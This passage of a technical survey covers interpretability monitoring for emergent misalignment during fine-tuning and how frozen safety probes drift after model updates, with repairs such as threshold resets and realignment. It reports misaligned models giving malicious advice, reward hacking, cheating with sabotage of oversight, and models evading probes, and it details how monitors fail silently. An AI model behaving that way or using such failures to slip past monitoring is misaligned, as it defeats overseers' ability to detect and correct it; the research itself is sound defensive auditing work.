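Training had three phases. The network memorised the training data until epoch 1,400. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while ordinary training and test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised solution. The internal measures therefore began changing about 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped.

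This is the longest internal lead in the literature on phase changes covered here, but nobody could have acted on it during the run, because the measures require the five frequencies, which the researchers got from the finished network. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually derive a progress measure from a completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues write that they have no general way to predict when the transition will come, although course notes from Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, describe the result as though tracking the circuits could have predicted grokking 2,000 epochs ahead.

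One of their measures, the sum of the squared weights, can be computed without knowing the mechanism. It also fell smoothly while the circuit was forming. An auditor could have tracked it from the start, but its fall doesn't show what the network is learning or when test accuracy will jump.

Theory has been better at predicting what will happen than when it will happen. Barez and colleagues cite a 2023 explanation of grokking by Varma and colleagues, in which weight decay favours the more efficient of two competing circuits. It correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising if it is trained further on too little data.

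### The local learning coefficient

Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside networks during training. Its researchers want to locate stages of training without first reverse-engineering the model. Their main candidate measure is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how freely the weights can change without raising the loss.

Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

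V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the LLC and m is a whole number that is 1 in simple cases, so that the logarithm disappears. Take a model with two weights, u and v. If its loss is u² + v², the settings within ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If its loss is (u + v)², raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing. The settings then form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc 100-fold and the strip only 10-fold. A lower LLC means that more changes to the weights leave the loss alone, and in this theory it also means a simpler solution.

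Nobody can calculate that volume directly for a real network. Researchers instead sample weight settings near a checkpoint w*, favouring those with low loss, and compute

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They treated each plateau in the LLC curve as a boundary between stages, which gave five stages. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer common phrases. In the third stage it formed the heads that copy information from the previous token, and in the fourth the induction heads. Most stages matched a change they also found in the model's structure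 or behaviour, and other seeds gave similar divisions.

The third stage comes closest to a precursor for induction heads, because half of the circuit was in place before the other half. An auditor would recognise it as a precursor only if they already knew the circuit.

Researchers can choose the LLC before training starts, which they can't do with the grokking measures, but it is harder to locate the stages while training is under way. Hoogland and colleagues found the plateaus by smoothing the curve and looking for points where its slope was close to zero, and a plateau is hard to recognise until the curve has moved on from it. The LLC also doesn't show what the model has learned, so they needed separate tests for each stage.

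Evidence from larger models is limited. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes this line of work as confined so far to relatively small networks, with preliminary validation. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that with standard settings on Pythia-1B, the estimator's sampling moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. The resulting estimate no longer describes the neighbourhood of the checkpoint.

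The three confined the sampling to a region where predictions stayed the same, and also measured a simpler quantity, the Fisher trace, which adds up how steeply the loss rises in every direction. They used interventions to find which of the model's 144 components were responsible for matching nested brackets, then examined all 154 public checkpoints. When a component's Fisher trace changed between two checkpoints, its effect on the predictions tended to change as well, with a median correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so the measure is of little use for identifying which component is developing. Because the two changes cover the same interval, the correlation also can't show that the geometry changes first. Pythia-1B learned bracket matching only gradually and partially, reaching about 60% accuracy, so there was no sharp transition to predict.

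### Emergent misalignment during fine-tuning

Induction heads and modular addition are useful examples because researchers understand their mechanisms, but neither is a safety problem. Emergent misalignment is closer to what auditors care about. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, fine-tuned on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Other narrow datasets have the same effect. When a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice was asked for ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

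In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) measured when misalignment appears during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps and compared each checkpoint with a model trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both random seeds. Across the seven affected runs, the last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36. By then the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed abruptly. Its alignment stayed close to the baseline until step 8 and was much worse soon after.

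The onset varied between seeds even within one model. Qwen3-235B's last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. The onset also depended heavily on the data. With reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, on average only 39% of the way through learning the task.

"Safe" here means that 720 graded completions showed no statistically significant difference, so a larger test might have put the onset earlier. More seriously, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts. Something relevant had apparently changed in that model by a checkpoint that looked safe on ordinary prompts, and an internal signal would be most useful in such cases.

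Other behaviour may also change before alignment deteriorates. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 analysis by Arnold and Lörch in which alignment deteriorated last, after style and persona had changed. The analysis attributed only about 3% of the total behavioural shift to alignment. An auditor might therefore get some warning from the model's text alone.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE on GPT-4o's activations and ranked the SAE's 2.1 million features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning on bad data. They then added the top-ranked features to the model's activations, or subtracted them, to see which ones controlled misbehaviour. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original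 GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues next varied the share of bad examples in datasets of 6,000 examples. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the data was bad. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% when the bad examples were subtly wrong health advice, and at 75% when they were insecure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that such features could reveal undesirable behaviour earlier than a standard evaluation.

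Each mixture produced a separate finished model, so this lead in data share doesn't show that the feature would rise before the behaviour within one training run. It's also unclear how to count the models trained on 5% bad data. They scored zero on the misalignment test at the end of training, so an auditor who stopped those runs would have stopped models that passed. Perhaps they were slightly misaligned and the test missed it, because it used only 44 prompts and a strict pass-or-fail grader. In that case, some of the apparent lead comes from the test's low sensitivity.

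The team found the toxic persona feature by comparing models they already knew to be misaligned. To check whether it would turn up without that knowledge, they ranked features by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, and it was still among the top 100. Someone would then have had to inspect those 100 features and recognise the important one.

### A monitor calibrated before the test runs

The most direct test of timing is by Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They worked with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and built a direction in activation space for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations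 and computed how far the average had moved along each direction:

Δsₜ = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · dₜ

Here h̄ₖ is the average activation at checkpoint k, h̄₀ is the average before fine-tuning, and dₜ is the direction for trait t. A separate statistical model, fitted on other fine-tuning runs, predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. The monitor raised a flag when the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

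The researchers settled all of this before testing the monitor on three new datasets. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints where misalignment was above 6%, and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 251. A monitor based on training loss missed 47% of the checkpoints above 6%.

The monitor detected dangerous behaviour very well but gave little warning of it. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised its first flag before the behaviour crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero. Llama trained on risky financial advice had the longest average lead, at ten steps, or one checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints need a full behavioural evaluation.

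Two details make the timing look a little better. Checkpoints were ten steps apart, so when both signals appeared at the same checkpoint, the internal change could have come a few steps earlier. Also, all five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, and none came from the 12 runs that never did. A flag was therefore a reliable sign of a problem with the run, even when the flagged checkpoint was not yet dangerous.

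The monitor detected more than the fact that the model had changed. In a further test, the group trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on the harmless answers moved Llama's activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, but raised the predicted misalignment only 21% as much.

The monitor was less reliable on other kinds of training. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. When all the weights were updated instead, the same monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. The activations finished moving within ten steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA, so the size of the movement no longer tracked the progress of misalignment. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous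 checkpoint, and after recalibration it missed 16%. The monitor also failed on models already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

Calibration also requires examples of the problem. When the researchers withheld most of the datasets that reliably cause misalignment, the miss rate rose to 68%. A developer would need to deliberately train several misaligned models and hope that a real failure resembled them. It might not, because results from such models may not carry over even to similar ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results from these models depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe.

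### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Evidence on timing is weakest for reinforcement learning, although this is where models learn to exploit graders. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers in areas such as health and law. Misalignment increased during training, and it increased more in a version of the model without safety training. Later checkpoints also became less coherent, so the team reported results from the latest checkpoint that was still mostly coherent, which makes it hard to tell from the results when misalignment began.

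In their written reasoning, models rewarded for wrong answers also mentioned personas other than ChatGPT, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona, much more often than models rewarded for correct answers.

In a separate experiment, the team trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active than before training, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. This is better evidence for the feature than the data mixtures provide, because the feature detected a problem that the main test missed, and the team hadn't used this kind of misbehaviour to select it. But the experiment only compares the model before and after training, so it doesn't show whether the feature became more active before the cheating began, at the same time or later.

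Ordinary behavioural logs can also give warning in reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that the number of turns an agent took per task rose sharply about 15 steps before its reward collapsed. It recommends saving a checkpoint and intervening when the count passes roughly 1.5 times its usual level, but cautions that this is only a rule of thumb. A collapsing run is a different problem from a misaligned one, but turn counts are very easy to track, so an internal signal should outperform measures like this before anyone relies on it.

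### How often the internal signal came first

| Study | Internal signal | Timing relative to behaviour | When the researchers settled on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Induction-head score | Same window | Before this analysis, from work on smaller models |
| Nanda and colleagues | Loss with five frequencies kept or removed | Began about 8,000 epochs earlier | After training |
| Hoogland and colleagues | Plateaus in the LLC | Coincided with most stages | Measure before, boundaries afterwards |
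| Wang and colleagues | Toxic persona feature | Lower share of bad data, no timing within a run | After finding misaligned models |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Movement along seven trait directions | Earlier in 4 runs, same checkpoint in 16, later in 4 | Before the test runs |

Researchers found the signal with the long lead only afterwards, and the signal fixed in advance had a median lead of zero. A few studies can't establish a general rule, and there are exceptions. For example, He and colleagues' probe for plural subjects worked before the model could choose the right verb. But that kind of lead is less likely in post-training, because by then a model has largely learned to turn its activations into words.

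A signal found after a training run comes too late to trigger an audit in that run, but researchers can test it on the next one. For the toxic persona feature, they would choose the feature and an alarm level in advance, then track the feature and the behaviour through new runs, including harmless ones to count false alarms. The checkpoints would have to be closer together than the warning time they hope to find. With DeepSeek-V3.1, which was still safe at step 8 and clearly misaligned soon after, that means checking every step or two.

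## How representations move and when an old probe stops working

An alarm threshold chosen in advance is useful only if a probe's scores still mean the same thing at the next checkpoint, and often they don't. Representational drift is a change between checkpoints in the activations that encode the same property. Even when the property remains as readable as before, drift can make a frozen probe (one fitted on an earlier checkpoint and applied unchanged) unreliable. The severity depends on how the activations moved and on whether the auditor needs only the ranking of the scores or also a working threshold.

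### Translation, rescaling and rotation

A frozen probe computes w·h + b from each activation h. Training can change h in three simple ways, and real updates mix them.

In a translation, every activation moves by the same vector d and every score changes by w·d, so only movement along the probe's direction matters. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports that models trained against a frozen probe evade it by moving activations across its boundary. In a rescaling, the activations spread out or contract around a centre, and the scores do the same. In a rotation, the activations turn together, and the probe's direction no longer points from one class to the other. If the classes are round clouds of equal width and the line between their centres turns by an angle θ away from the probe's direction, only a fraction cos θ of the distance between the centres lies along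 that direction.

Suppose a probe's scores on benign and harmful prompts are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for benign prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a 1% false alarm rate. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the threshold is 1.03 standard deviations above the new benign average, and about 15% of benign prompts exceed it. AUC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores.

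| Change to the activations | False alarms | Detection | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Translation, all scores up by 1.3 | 15% | 98% | 0.98 |
| Translation, all scores down by 1.3 | 0.01% | 26% | 0.98 |
| Rescaling, all scores multiplied by 1.5 | 6% | 93% | 0.98 |
| Rotation by 30° around the benign average | 1% | 61% | 0.97 |
| Rotation by 60° around the benign average | 1% | 20% | 0.86 |

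The downward translation is the most dangerous for an audit. The probe raises fewer flags, so the model looks cleaner, but the probe now misses three in four harmful prompts while its AUC stays the same. A small rotation lowers AUC too, but it lowers the detection rate far more. A new threshold can correct for a translation or a uniform rescaling, but not for a rotation, because a rotation changes the order of the scores.

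### Four model families where old probes kept working

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, published in October 2026, Marios Tsatsos fitted probes on four pretrained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, three from the Qwen2.5 family and one Llama 3.1. He applied each probe unchanged to the developer's own chat version of the model and to a distilled reasoning model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek had made the reasoning model by fine-tuning the same base on 800,000 samples curated with its stronger R1 model. The probes separated unsafe from safe requests in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts with alarming words in both classes, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

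The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 30° to 35° in the distilled models and by 17° to 34° in the chat models. Even so, the frozen probes' AUC, which started between 0.88 and 0.93, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The angle was therefore a poor guide to how much the AUC would change. Directions that Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so a large angle may only reflect a general change in the model.

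The frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the class separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% predicted by the cosine rule. Part of the rotation may have been into directions that the probe gives no weight, which would not have reduced the separation. But this result comes from four models, and the chat models showed no consistent difference from the rule's predictions.

The AUC also stayed stable for a less reassuring reason: the classes were easier to separate in the successors than in their base models, which made up for the frozen probes fitting less well. Probes newly fitted to the successors beat the frozen ones by 0.006 to 0.033 in AUC.

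Tsatsos also looked at checkpoints trained from these bases by reinforcement learning alone, and their representations had hardly changed. For the same prompt, the cosine between old and new activations averaged at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and AUC changed by at most 0.002. He left these checkpoints out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. For the same reason, they don't show that probes keep working through the much longer reinforcement learning runs at large laboratories.

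The thresholds did worse than the AUC. At the default threshold, the frozen probes flagged between 38% and 68% of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in the distilled models, compared with between 29% and 42% in the base models.

### Frequent failures after fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, June 2026) found many more failures. Duan fitted probes for four properties on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, at six layers and with five random seeds, then applied 12 kinds of update to the models and rescored the frozen probes. Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores weights or activations in fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. The other seven used LoRA fine-tuning. This gave 2,520 test cells, each combining a model, property, update, layer and seed. Duan counted an AUC drop of at least 0.05 as large.

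| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA merged into the model's weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Merging LoRA weights into the model leaves its computation almost unchanged and, as expected, nearly the same cells failed before and after merging. The 1,680 fine-tuned cells therefore come from only four distinct training runs per model. The evidence that fine-tuning can break probes is strong, but the percentages describe these runs and are not a general failure rate.

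How often a probe had a large drop depended heavily on the property it monitored. Across all updates, the privacy probe, which looks for personal information in the text, had large drops in 57% of cells. The rate was 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for a probe that Duan calls refusal-compliance. These rates include the quantised models, on which probes almost never failed. Among fine-tuned models alone, the privacy probe had a large drop in at least 82% of cells.

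Some of this difference comes from the starting points. The privacy probe began with a median AUC of 0.85 and the refusal-compliance probe with 0.99. If the scores follow bell curves, the privacy probe's AUC falls by 0.05 after it loses about 19% of its class separation, while the refusal-compliance probe has to lose about 35% for the same drop. But the privacy probe's median drop was 0.089, well over 0.05. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to rewrite text without personal information, which may have changed the activations the probe reads.

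### Why the two studies disagree

The monitored property is the most obvious candidate for explaining why the two studies' results differ. Duan's refusal-compliance probe used XSTest, the same prompts as Tsatsos, and was the most stable of the four. Even if all its large drops came from fine-tuned models, they would account for only 12% of its fine-tuned cells, so the two studies nearly agree on this dataset.

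However, fine-tuning can make probes perform worse on XSTest. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on a few hundred examples of refusals. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that ordinary probes on XSTest then lost 0.05 to 0.10 in AUC, averaged over layers.

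Layer choice explains little of the gap between Tsatsos's and Duan's results. Tsatsos used the layer that worked best on the base model and Duan used six fixed layers, but when Tsatsos applied a simpler probe at every layer, the largest loss was only 0.030. Layer choice mattered more for Shire and Kim, who found changes of at most 0.006 at the layers they had selected and losses of up to 0.106 at other layers.

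The input format might explain more. Tsatsos gave every model raw text and averaged the activations of the last eight tokens. Duan used the chat format and read a single activation at the end of the prompt, which depends more on how the model has learned to begin a reply. Shire and Kim tested a similar change on the step from the pretrained OLMo-2 7B to its supervised fine-tuned version. When they averaged over the user's message, AUC rose by 0.003. When they read only the last position, it fell by as much as 0.048. They also selected a new layer for that comparison, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

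The amount of training can't be the main explanation, because distillation on 800,000 samples did less damage than Duan's small LoRA runs. The subject of the training may matter more. In Duan's study, the harmfulness probe lost only 0.017 after privacy training but did much worse after safety training. However, Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a Mistral model with LoRA, on safety data among other things, and their median loss was only 0.009. They don't explain the difference from Duan. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so an auditor can't assume that a new update will resemble Tsatsos's cases rather than Duan's.

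### When false alarms rise and AUC stays the same

Both studies judged probes mainly by AUC. Shire and Kim tested what happens when a developer keeps a fixed threshold after a model update. They fitted probes for harmful prompts on one public model, set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probes and threshold unchanged to that model's successor. They ran 18 such tests, covering 16 updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters.

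In the worst case, the update from the pretrained Mistral-7B to its chat version, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 tests. This result is very close to the upward translation in the worked example. False alarms at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. None of the probes needed attention by Duan's criteria, which use AUC.

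| Update | False alarms, after ÷ before | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% | 37% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, pretrained 8B | 3.2 | 42% | 57% |
| OLMo-2 7B, pretrained to supervised | 5.9 | 71% | 90% |
| OLMo-2 7B, supervised to preference-trained | 1.05 | 83% | 84% |
| OLMo-2 7B, preference-trained to final | 1.06 | 83% | 84% |
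| Tulu-3 8B, supervised to preference-trained | 0.78 | 83% | 78% |
| Tulu-3 8B, preference-trained to final | 0.91 | 83% | 81% |

The first row matters most for audits. After the update, the probe raised fewer false alarms but missed at least twice as many harmful prompts, while its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. This is the only such case among the 18, so it doesn't show how often probes fail without a clear drop in AUC.

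In most cases, two numbers describe what happened to the threshold. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities afterwards. Shire and Kim moved each old score s to

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counted how many of the moved scores exceeded the old threshold. This reproduced the real change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 tests whose predictions they had fixed in advance. Using only the shift in the mean, without the change in spread, worked in 73%. Most of the damage to thresholds therefore looks like translation and rescaling of the scores. The fit was looser in the tests where the rate had really moved, at 77%.

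An auditor can turn this into a check that needs no new labels by running stored benign prompts through the new checkpoint, computing the mean and spread of their scores, and estimating the new false-alarm rate from the bell curve. Across many layers, this check found 92% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly passed 90% of the rest. A check based on AUC found 2% of the same changes. Counting the stored prompts that scored above the old threshold worked about as well as the estimate, so there is little reason to use a more complicated method.

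Measures of how similar two models' activations are don't replace this count. The pretrained Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 scored at least 0.993 out of 1 on a standard similarity measure at every layer, but false alarms still tripled.

Looser thresholds are somewhat less fragile. With a 5% target, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in five tests instead of ten. But the Mistral chat update still multiplied it by about five, so auditors should measure the rate at the threshold they use.

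### Which stages of training move probes most

In the OLMo-2 rows above, the large change comes at supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages change little. Some of the large change may come from the input format, because the pretrained model was given raw text and the supervised model was given chat-formatted text. Still, other studies find the same pattern.

*Fighting the Drift* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, is the most direct test. According to Shire and Kim, it applied frozen probes to OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B at the supervised, preference and reinforcement learning stages, and compared them at each stage with a fresh probe fitted to that checkpoint. Most of the gap between frozen and fresh probes had appeared by the end of the supervised stage. Shire and Kim also describe *The Base Case* (2026), another anonymous submission, which studied OLMo-3 7B and Apertus-8B. It found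 that post-training preserved the ranking of examples but shifted the threshold, and that updates to an already post-trained model moved the threshold less than updates to a pretrained one.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across the training stages of two OLMo models. The directions from the supervised, preference-trained and final reasoning models were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. The cosine between the pretrained model and the later ones was 0.72 at 7 billion parameters (an angle of about 44°) and 0.83 at 32 billion (about 34°). Some of that difference could come from fitting the probes separately, since Tsatsos points out that two fitted probes can differ even when the underlying directions agree.

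It makes sense that supervised fine-tuning reorganises activations the most, because it turns a text predictor into an assistant. But the later stages in these open models are fairly light. *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), a blog post about a paper from the research group FAR.AI, describes how ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks cut the AUC of deception probes outside coding from 0.991 to 0.376, which is worse than guessing.

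Drift within a stage can also start early. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the pretrained Mistral-7B with LoRA for 25, 100 or 400 steps on each of three datasets. Safety data moved the false-alarm rate much further from its target than general instructions did. On one safety dataset, the rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target after 25 steps and about half that after 100 and 400 steps. Each dataset had only one training run, but the results don't support skipping a check because an update was short.

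Continued training on text can also make a probe useless. Dingeto (2026) reports in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The models trained in the paper are small: a toy network for template-built stories and Pythia-160M, which has roughly 1/40 as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter models above. Probes may decay at a different speed in larger models, and how much a step changes a model can vary widely with the learning rate. The cause of the decay probably does carry over to larger models, since the same information could still be accessed afresh throughout training, as the repair described below shows.

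### Old dictionaries on fine-tuned models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned separate copies of the small chat model Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, mathematics, refusals and tool use, then ran activations from before and after training through an SAE fitted on the original model. At a late layer, the cosine similarity between the old and new SAE features fell to 0.74 after 400 examples of logical inference and 0.56 after 2,000, when the similarity between the activations themselves was still 0.96. Early layers changed much less.

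Neither figure is a good measure of how much the model changed. A cosine of 0.96 is an angle of 16°, and a few very large values that all activations share can make two vectors look more alike than they are. The SAE figure may overstate the change, because a feature is active only above a threshold and a small movement near that threshold can switch it on or off. A comparison with random movements of the same size would show how much of the fall comes from this effect, but Chopra didn't make one.

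Other studies suggest that an old dictionary still describes a fine-tuned model fairly well, but the meaning of its entries can shift. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue that the same features stay relevant while fine-tuning changes when and how strongly they are active. Tsatsos reports that, in their work, dictionaries fitted on pretrained models reconstructed the chat models' activations only 7% to 8% worse. He also describes an earlier experiment by Kissane and colleagues, in which a dictionary from the pretrained Mistral-7B preserved 98.9% of the chat model's prediction performance, compared with 99.0% for a dictionary fitted on the chat model itself. The same approach reconstructed activations poorly in an early Gemma model. An auditor who reuses a dictionary should therefore check its reconstruction error and reread the texts that activate any feature the audit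 relies on.

In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and found that 100 features accounted for 25% of the total change. They could predict 57 of those 100 before training by putting worked solutions from the training data in the model's prompt and recording which features moved. An auditor could use the same method before a fine-tuning run to list the features to recheck, instead of rereading thousands.

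### Resetting the threshold

The easiest repair is to keep the probe and move its threshold. The auditor runs a stored set of benign prompts through the new checkpoint and sets the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. In the worked example, this raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.63. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in nine tests, and the average false-alarm rate came within 2% of its target in all of them.

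Resetting the threshold fixes the false-alarm rate but doesn't guarantee detection, because no threshold can recover separation between classes that is lost when representations rotate. After the Mistral chat update, the reset probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before it. On a second dataset, it caught 63%, down from 71%.

The benign prompts also have to resemble those used to set the original threshold. *The Base Case* found that matching on a different kind of traffic left the rate off target. The set also has to be free of harmful prompts, because with 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, about ten prompts determine where the threshold falls. When Shire and Kim added the ten harmful prompts that the probe scored highest, the threshold rose above every benign prompt and detection fell below 2%. A developer who collects "benign" prompts from live traffic without checking them could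 cause some of this damage by accident.

Using unlabelled traffic directly is risky for the same reason. One such method keeps the threshold at the same rank among recent scores. This worked when 1% of traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the method treated the extra harmful prompts as drift, and detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

### Realigning the activations

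Realignment tries to undo the movement itself. The auditor runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new checkpoints, which gives pairs of activations, and finds the matrix A and vector c that make the sum of

‖h_old − (A·h_new + c)‖²

over all pairs as small as possible. The frozen probe then scores A·h_new + c in place of h_new. A can be any matrix, usually with a penalty on large entries, or the auditor can restrict it to rotations and reflections. The method needs no labels, but it does need the old checkpoint or its stored activations on those prompts.

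Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC, which is a low bar, but the typical results were much better. The privacy probe started with an AUC of 0.855, lost 0.13 to 0.15, and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861 after realignment. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the improvement came from the real correspondence between the checkpoints.

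Dingeto's probes also recovered fully in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss. The rest required stretching or shearing the activations in a few dozen directions, so a map restricted to rotations can leave a lot of drift uncorrected.

However, realignment doesn't reliably fix the threshold. On every set of updates Shire and Kim tested, the unrestricted map left the false-alarm rate more than 1.5 times too high or too low in all nine cases, and the rotation-only map did so in three to six. This is expected because a tight threshold depends on the extreme end of the benign scores. In the worked example, a leftover shift of 0.3 doubles the false alarms but has little effect on anything else. Auditors who realign a probe should therefore reset its threshold afterwards.

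Realignment can fail on AUC as well. In *Fighting the Drift*, it closed much of the gap to freshly trained probes, but it sometimes levelled off below them and sometimes did worse than the unrepaired frozen probe. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) used unlabelled text to move probes between six models from four families, and found that closer alignment of the activations did not mean better transfer. The alignment map minimises error over all directions, and the property an auditor cares about may take up very few of them.

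A more basic limit for auditing is that realignment translates the new model's activations into the old model's terms. If training has given the model a new way to represent deception, ordinary prompts won't elicit it, so the fitting procedure will have no data on how to map it.

### Refitting with labels

The repair that takes the most work is to fit a fresh probe on labelled examples from the new checkpoint. This works for any kind of drift, as long as a linear probe can still read the property. In 42 cells that Duan tested, refitting recovered a median of 98% of the AUC that the frozen probe had lost. Post-training can even make fresh probes more accurate. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), fresh probes for truth made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the pretrained models, however many labels they had.

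Labels can become wrong as a model trains. An auditor can reuse old labels for harmful prompts, because a request for a bomb recipe is harmful whichever model reads it. But a deception label depends on what the model believes and does. The same false answer may be a lie from one checkpoint and an honest mistake from a later one, so someone may have to generate and label new examples.

A fresh probe also has its own scale, so if its average score on deployment traffic is higher than the old probe's, the model may have changed or the scales may just differ. To keep a record that can be compared over time, an auditor can leave the old probe frozen and run both probes on the same labelled examples. If only the fresh probe works, the activations have drifted. If neither works, refitting the same kind of probe again won't show whether the information is gone.

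### Which updates should require revalidation

Old probes should get at least a quick check after any update that changes the weights, because neither the size of the update nor the similarity of the activations before and after it reliably predicts how much worse the probes will perform. How much more testing they need depends on the update.

| Update | Before relying on the old probe |
|---|---|
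| Supervised fine-tuning of a pretrained model | Refit the probe and set a new threshold |
| Later fine-tuning, including LoRA | Measure AUC and detection on labelled examples, reset the threshold, and realign or refit if AUC has fallen |
| Preference training or reinforcement learning | Do the same, even though the change is often small |
| Continued pretraining | Test on labelled examples at each audited checkpoint and refit if needed |
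| A new release of the same model | Treat it as fine-tuning, even if the version number barely changes |
| Quantisation alone | Spot-check AUC and the false-alarm rate |
| A new chat format or system prompt | Measure false alarms and detection again, even if the weights are unchanged |

The case for refitting is strongest after supervised fine-tuning, where several studies find most of the drift. The open checkpoints changed little during reinforcement learning, but the advice for that stage is more cautious than they alone would justify, because frontier developers train for longer and auditors most want a deception probe to work there. Quantisation rarely caused large drops, so a full revalidation each time would usually be unnecessary, though Duan tested only two models. The last row is based on Shire and Kim's results, which depended heavily on the format and on which tokens they read.

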